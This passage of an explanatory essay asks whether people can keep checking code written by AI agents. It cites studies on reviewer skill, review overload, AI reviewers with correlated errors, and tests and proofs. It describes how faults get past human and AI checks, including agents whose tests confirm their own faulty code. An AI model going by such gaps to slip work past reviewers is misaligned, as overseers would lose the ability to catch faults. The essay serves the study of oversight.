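In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made much the same argument about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider its human operators unreliable, then expect those operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. By then the operators are out of practice, and a failing process needs more skill than usual. Classroom teaching is a poor replacement for practice, because people forget knowledge they don't use. Former manual operators watched over the automated plants of her day, and she warned that later generations would lack their skills. Operators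 of the most successful systems might need the most training, because they would so rarely have to step in.

Senior programmers who review agents' work today are in a similar position, since most of them learned by writing code themselves. But a plant operator may have only seconds to react, and Bainbridge cites evidence that nobody can pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. A reviewer can take a break from a pull request and come back to it, or run the program fifty times on a test computer. Bainbridge's argument applies more directly to agents that act on live systems.

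Some evidence supports the third premise. In Shen and Tamkin's study, participants who used AI fell furthest behind on debugging questions, and companies employ fewer young developers. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% said they sometimes worked without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

The second premise doesn't specify what kind of practice checkers need. If people learn to review by reviewing, agents give them more practice than ever. But Bainbridge thought this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and a reviewer who misses a fault may not find out for months, or ever. So people may learn less from reading a lot of code than from writing some and seeing it fail.

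### More changes than reviewers can read

Reviewers can run out of time even if they lose no skill. For example, ten reviewers who each have ten hours a week can spend half an hour on each of 200 changes. If agents raise the number of changes to 600 a week, the reviewers can spend only ten minutes on each, or keep spending half an hour and leave two-thirds unread.

Suppose one change in ten has a serious fault, and a reviewer finds 60% of faults in half an hour but only 30% in ten minutes (the numbers are invented).

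| Week | Faulty changes | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 changes, half an hour each | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 600 changes, ten minutes each | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| 600 changes, a random 200 read for half an hour | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| 600 changes, the riskiest 200 read for half an hour | 60 | 24 | 36 |

The last row assumes that the riskiest third contains 40 of the 60 faulty changes. Choosing which changes to read carefully helps more than reading them all quickly, but someone has to know the software well enough to choose. The company could also have its agents make fewer changes.

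In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of programmers agreed that reading code line by line can't keep up with the amount agents produce. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research, describes data from the analytics company Faros on 22,000 developers. Individual output had risen by May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had each grown several times faster.

How much code each person submits may affect whether it gets reviewed more than whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people who run fleets of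 agents, the rate was below 30%. Detection relies on traces that AI tools leave behind, so some of the apparently human pull requests probably contained AI-written code too.

### How well people find faults

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well people check AI-written code. Each of 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a fault that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

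Participants found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on successful attempts, though some of that time must have gone into the repair.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the pattern supports the premise that checking takes programming skill and not just practice with the tools.

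Visible failures may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent fault came right after a task with failing checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small too, but they fit Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

Outside experiments, many people check less than this. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) analysed scientists' descriptions of how they checked AI-written code. About 53% mentioned running it, 19% reading it and 3% using a set of tests. Running the refund program once with an ordinary order wouldn't reveal that it counts from the wrong date.

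*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 users of AI assistants in Bangladesh, mostly software developers. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Only 10% to 13% of those with up to seven years of programming experience said so, compared with about half of the 41 people with eight years or more. Nearly everyone had accepted AI-written code that turned out to have a subtle bug, but this is not very informative, since most programmers could say the same about code written by people. Careful readers, however, reported accepting such bugs less often.

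A single survey can't show why the more experienced programmers are more careful. They may have become careful as they gained experience, in which case today's juniors will too. But if they are careful because they learned to program before AI assistants existed, the juniors may never catch up, and fewer people may be able to check AI-written software in the future.

Surveys about checking AI-written code also rely on programmers to judge their own work, and programmers have misjudged how AI affects their speed. The best-known example comes from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%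 and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

A follow-up that began in August 2025 did not reproduce that slowdown. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the speedup, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. This reluctance also suggests that some experienced programmers now get less practice at working unaided.

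Self-reports remain hard to trust. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Programmers who misjudge their own speed could also misjudge how carefully they read code.

### AI reviewers

One proposed answer to the shortage is to have AI check code as well as write it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open source projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The AI reviewers were shown the change and the rest of the code but weren't told that the change contained a bug.

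The best model, Claude Opus 5, listed the bug among its five most important findings in 71.9% of cases. A model released about five months earlier did so in 47.7%. Each review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes, so reviewing all 600 changes in the earlier example would cost about $1,800 a week.

Yang and colleagues built their test so that human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs and missed the other half, so the 50% score they give people doesn't measure how good people are at finding bugs. Opus 5 found 64% of the bugs people had missed. Together, people and the model would have caught 82%. The test leaves out bugs that nobody has ever found, so the true share that people catch is probably lower, and so is the model's.

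AI reviewers did worse on two large private projects at one company, and their scores fell by up to 25.5%. Fewer of the bugs in those projects were visible in the changed lines, and finding them took more knowledge of the project. Human reviewers were better at catching code that would be hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs.

An AI reviewer could also make the remaining human work harder. If it removed 72% of the 60 faulty changes in the example, about 17 would remain among nearly 560 changes. Even if reviewers missed nothing, they would find a fault in only about one change in 33, and they might stop looking closely. In the Copilot Reviewer study, maintainers who adopted an AI reviewer also ended up with more pull requests to review. In an experiment cited by Yang and colleagues, AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but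 not more serious ones, and saved them no time.

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults, only 9% get past both when their misses are independent, but the full 30% get past when they miss the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors tend to coincide, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Better models could therefore miss fewer faults but be less useful for checking each other.

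*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much two AI reviewers overlapped in the errors they found, using 30 AI-written texts with 150 planted errors. A new session of the model that wrote the texts found 56 errors, and a model from another company found 64. If the reviewers had been independent, about 24 errors would have been found by both (56 × 64 ÷ 150) and 96 by at least one. The actual figures were 35 and 85. Two sessions of the original model together found only 64, so the outside model did help. But two sessions of the outside model did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so it may simply have been the better reviewer. Only ten of the texts were code, and the study used early-2026 models.

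Human programmers can also make the same mistakes as each other. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs written by separate people to the same specification often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and found that the same few types of bug kept appearing. Most came from weaknesses in the specification. If the instructions for the refund program specify only "within 30 days", an author and a reviewer, whether people or models, could both assume that this means 30 days from the order. Someone who knows the shop's rule would notice the mistake.

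In a small example from *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early. But it missed a bug planted in the estimation method of a function that estimates a rate between two known rates. In all five attempts, it flagged a different issue and judged the method correct, because it had no specification of which method the author wanted.

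### Tests and proofs

An agent that has written the wrong refund rule may also write a test that confirms it, such as one checking that a customer who returns goods 31 days after ordering gets no refund. This weakens another reply, which is that nobody needs to read code if a computer can check what it does.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests caught significantly fewer faults when a model wrote them after its own faulty code than when it wrote them independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. It is better to write tests from the requirements, preferably before the code exists. But according to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), developers rarely write such tests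 before they prompt an AI tool.

A machine-checked proof covers every possible input, while a test covers only the cases somebody tried. A person or an AI model writes a formal specification, which states precisely what the program must do. An AI agent then writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. Because this checker doesn't depend on a model's judgement, it is a much stronger defence than a second AI reviewer against mistakes that AI models share.

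Somebody still has to check the specification. A program that never refunds anyone satisfies the reasonable-sounding rule "Never give a refund more than 30 days after delivery." Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, describe a similar specification, which a program could satisfy by returning zero. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) explains that a specification that is too weak accepts wrong programs, while one that is too strong rejects correct ones.

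AI can also help with this. In Amster and colleagues' tool, one model translates the formal specification into plain English without seeing the original request. Another model then judges whether the translation and the request describe the same behavior. A person could also read the translation, which may be much shorter than the program. The shop manager could then see, without knowing how to read code, that the translation doesn't include a rule for when a customer must get a refund.

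The tool can't find a mistake in the request itself. If the manager forgot about customers who never received their parcel, the specification may match the request and still leave them out. It is also hard to specify precisely what makes a web page confusing or what will make the code easy to change next year.

### The comparison with compilers

Programmers have already stopped reading one kind of code. A compiler translates what they write into instructions that a computer can run, and most programmers never look at those instructions. Some people see AI agents as the next step, with English as the new programming language and programmers no longer reading the code it produces.

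As the comparison with compilers implies, people can safely stop reading something once a reliable tool produces it, and they could lose the skill of reading it without much harm. Few programmers today can read a compiler's output fluently, and software still works. If agents almost never made mistakes in following clear instructions, reading code to find such mistakes would eventually waste people's time.

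But instructions in English are usually less clear than code. A programming language has rules for what each line means, so a compiler's output is either right or wrong, whatever the programmer intended. "Let customers return goods within 30 days" doesn't specify when the period starts, who pays for postage or what happens to a discount, so the agent has to decide. People can find those decisions by reading the code, but they may find many of them faster by asking the agent to list them or by trying the program on edge cases.

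A compiler also needs fewer experts to check it. Millions of people use the same one, so a few hundred specialists can study it, and each repair helps everyone. Agents write a different program each time. Even if experts checked an agent as thoroughly as they check a compiler, someone would still have to check the choices it made in each program, such as how a particular shop handles refunds.

### Which abilities people would still need

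Each reply would make some parts of oversight less necessary, but none would make them all unnecessary.

| Ability | If AI reviewers do most of the checking | If tests and proofs do | If agents become as reliable as compilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the program should do | Needed, because author and reviewer can share a misunderstanding | Needed to judge the specification | Needed to give complete instructions |
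| Reading code | Needed for risky changes and disputed findings | Needed less, if people can read the specification instead | Needed mainly by specialists |
| Finding faults | Needed for faults that AI reviewers tend to miss | Needed to think of cases the specification leaves out | Needed to find gaps in the instructions |
| Judging design | Needed, at least while people are better at it | Needed, because a proof doesn't make code easy to change | Needed less, if agents also make all later changes |
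| Authority to refuse | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The supply argument is mostly about reading code, which is the easiest of these abilities to replace. If tests and proofs do most of the checking, a shortage of people who can read code matters less, and some people who can't program can check part of the software. But finding faults may depend on having read and repaired a lot of code. Someone who has never seen a program fail because of a late parcel may not think to cover late parcels in the specification.

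People can practise this without waiting for real failures. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or train on a simulator. A software company could similarly insert faults into copies of old changes and tell reviewers afterwards what they missed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some of that improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks, and their confidence remained an equally poor guide to whether they had found the fault.
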